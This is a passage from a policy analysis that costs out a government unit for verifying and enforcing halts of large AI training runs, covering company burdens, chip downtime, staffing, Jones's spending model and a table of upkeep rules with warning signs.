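Reporting rules take companies very little effort to follow. Winter and Bullock estimate that a rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. The companies did not object to the idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes and stressed that the government must handle the information securely.

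Drills take more of the companies' staff time. Suppose each of five companies lends 20 people to the ten-day exercise and five people to each of the four three-day drills. That is 260 person-days per company, or 1,300 in total. If these employees cost an average of $1 million a year, their time would cost the companies $5.9 million. The companies would not want to send their best researchers, since Nolan reports that some at OpenAI can earn more than $10 million a year, or over $45,000 per working day. But inspectors need some practice with the people who can explain the logs.

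Interrupting computing can also be expensive. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, a site with 10,000 advanced chips loses $480,000 each day it is idle. Stopping one such site at each of five companies for a day would cost $2.4 million. A real suspension of 90 days would cost $43.2 million per site, and several times as much at the largest sites.

Some companies may be able to keep training while one site is down. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, describes Decoupled DiLoCo, a Google method in which separate groups of chips train the same model at their own pace. In a test with many simulated hardware failures, 88% of the computing did useful work, compared with 58% for a more conventional method. Google also used it to train a fairly small model across four US regions. Training this way would make a drill at one site cheaper but the real order harder to enforce, because shutting one building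 might leave the run going elsewhere. The order should therefore name the run and cover every site that contributes to it.

The risk of leaking company secrets is the hardest cost to estimate. If a leak would cost a company $1 billion and a year of drills had a 0.1% chance of causing one at each company, the expected cost would be $1 million per company, or $5 million for all five. At a 1% chance, the total would be $50 million, which is more than the whole unit costs. Inspectors could avoid most of this risk by practising on a test cluster that contains nothing valuable, but they would get less practice at finding their way around a real site.

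With the lower figure for secrets, the companies' costs total $13.3 million a year. Adding this to each design's extra cost raises the break-even point from $54.8 million to $72.5 million for the dedicated unit, and from $21.2 million to $38.9 million for the shared one. The companies' costs therefore weaken the case for the shared unit proportionally more, because its drills disrupt companies just as much as the dedicated unit's do.

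Better tools could lower these costs in a real emergency. IFP thinks that governments wanting reliable international limits on AI today would probably have to resort to large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns. Meters and other devices that revealed only what kind of work the chips were doing would let a company continue any work the limits didn't cover.

The government could also charge AI companies for the unit itself, as it charges nuclear plants for their regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges each operating reactor $5.55 million a year, plus $337 an hour for specific services such as inspections. Splitting the dedicated unit's budget among five AI companies would cost them $9.3 million each. About 95 reactors pay the nuclear fee, but with only five companies paying, the unit would lose a fifth of its income if one of them stopped training large models.

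### How much money can buy

Winter and Bullock would probably find these calculations too cautious. In their view, a measure is worth paying for even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted, because a 5% chance of improving the outcome of such an important technology is worth vastly more than the cost. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a version of their essay that calls for "an extraordinary amount" of spending, which is softer than the "almost unlimited" in another version. He agrees with their recommendations but warns that a determined government could use a new power more forcefully than its drafters imagined.

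Jones reaches a similar conclusion about the scale of spending with an economic model. It treats AI as a one-off risk to everyone's life and asks how much people would give up to reduce it. In simplified form:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Jones suggests cautious values for each. Spending 1% more reduces the risk by 0.01% of its level, which gives an effectiveness of 0.01. The risk is 1%, and an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption:

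0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8%

For the United States, that would mean roughly $500 billion a year, or about 10,000 times the dedicated unit's budget. In most of the cases Jones simulates, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even if people place no value on future generations. The exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

The effectiveness figure is a guess about all efforts to make AI safer, and Jones did not estimate it for inspectors. If extra money cannot be used to hire people who know how to verify that training has stopped, its effectiveness is close to zero, and the amount worth spending is also close to zero.

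The unit may struggle to hire enough specialists. IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification. The unit's inspectors and tool engineers alone would outnumber them. Bullock concedes that governments probably won't be able to match private salaries. *Research Engineer*, an advertisement for a post at Britain's AI Security Institute, lists most offers at between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a pension contribution of about 29% of base salary. Paying six specialists $10 million each would cost $60 million, more than the dedicated unit's whole budget.

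The companies also compete fiercely with each other for staff. Fortune (2026) reports that Google DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in 2023, but about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. There are also hiring delays that higher pay cannot shorten. UK AISI tells applicants that ordinary security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and that the highest level usually requires ten.

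The objection is weaker for most of the 120 posts. Inspectors who fit meters or secure evidence do not need to be leading AI researchers, and people from auditing, engineering or policing could learn much of the work. Training 20 of them for six months would cost about $3 million in pay at the unit's rates. Verification specialists may be scarce partly because few employers have ever paid for the work. Steady funding could therefore make the field grow over several years, though it could do very little in the month after an order.

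This supports spending early on training and tools, but not an unlimited budget. Winter and Bullock's argument is strongest for the first few tens of millions of dollars, which could cut the response time from 18 months to three. The second $46.6 million would have to shorten it further, which the government could check by timing an exercise. If another 50 staff didn't speed up the response because every team was waiting for the same three log specialists, the government should stop hiring and train more log specialists.

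### Upkeep rules and warning signs

The unit's budget could shrink long before its headcount does, because training is easy to cut while keeping the staff in place. Defense One (2025) reported that a proposed American budget that year included a $45 million cut to cyber-defence education and training. The next year's proposal would have taken about $707 million from the country's cybersecurity agency, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026), although Congress often changes such plans. That $707 million would pay for the dedicated unit for 15 years.

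A rising hourly cost can also be a warning that staff are leaving. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's hourly rate rose from $318 to $337 in a year, mainly because it expected to have about 121 fewer people doing direct work, many of whom had resigned. Its overheads hardly changed, so they were spread over fewer hours. An enforcement unit could likewise lose inspectors while its budget stayed nearly the same, and its cost per inspector would rise.

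The intervals and limits below are assumptions, and the unit should adjust them as drills show how quickly each part declines.

| Part of the order | Upkeep rule | Sign of hollowing out |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power and definition of a "large" run | Lawyers check both against current training methods every six months and keep a draft order ready | The definition misses a run that evaluators consider dangerous |
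| Decision chain | The people who would sign rehearse twice a year, and within a month of taking office | Deputies keep attending in their place |
| Inspectors | Drill every three months, with at least three people for each rare skill | Fewer than half have taken part in a full-scale exercise |
| Evaluators | Test a current model every quarter | Their most recent work is on a model that companies have replaced |
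| Test tools and secure computing | Add new tasks every month and rehearse an unannounced handover once a year | Leading models pass nearly every task |
| Records of chips and data centres | Visit a random sample of sites every year | More than one entry in ten is wrong |
| Company contacts | Phone them every quarter, sometimes at night | Calls reach people who have left or cannot stop a run |

An outside auditor should see these results every quarter, since the unit's managers have a reason to play them down. If two signs appear in the same quarter, the auditor should call and time a surprise drill rather than wait for the yearly exercise.
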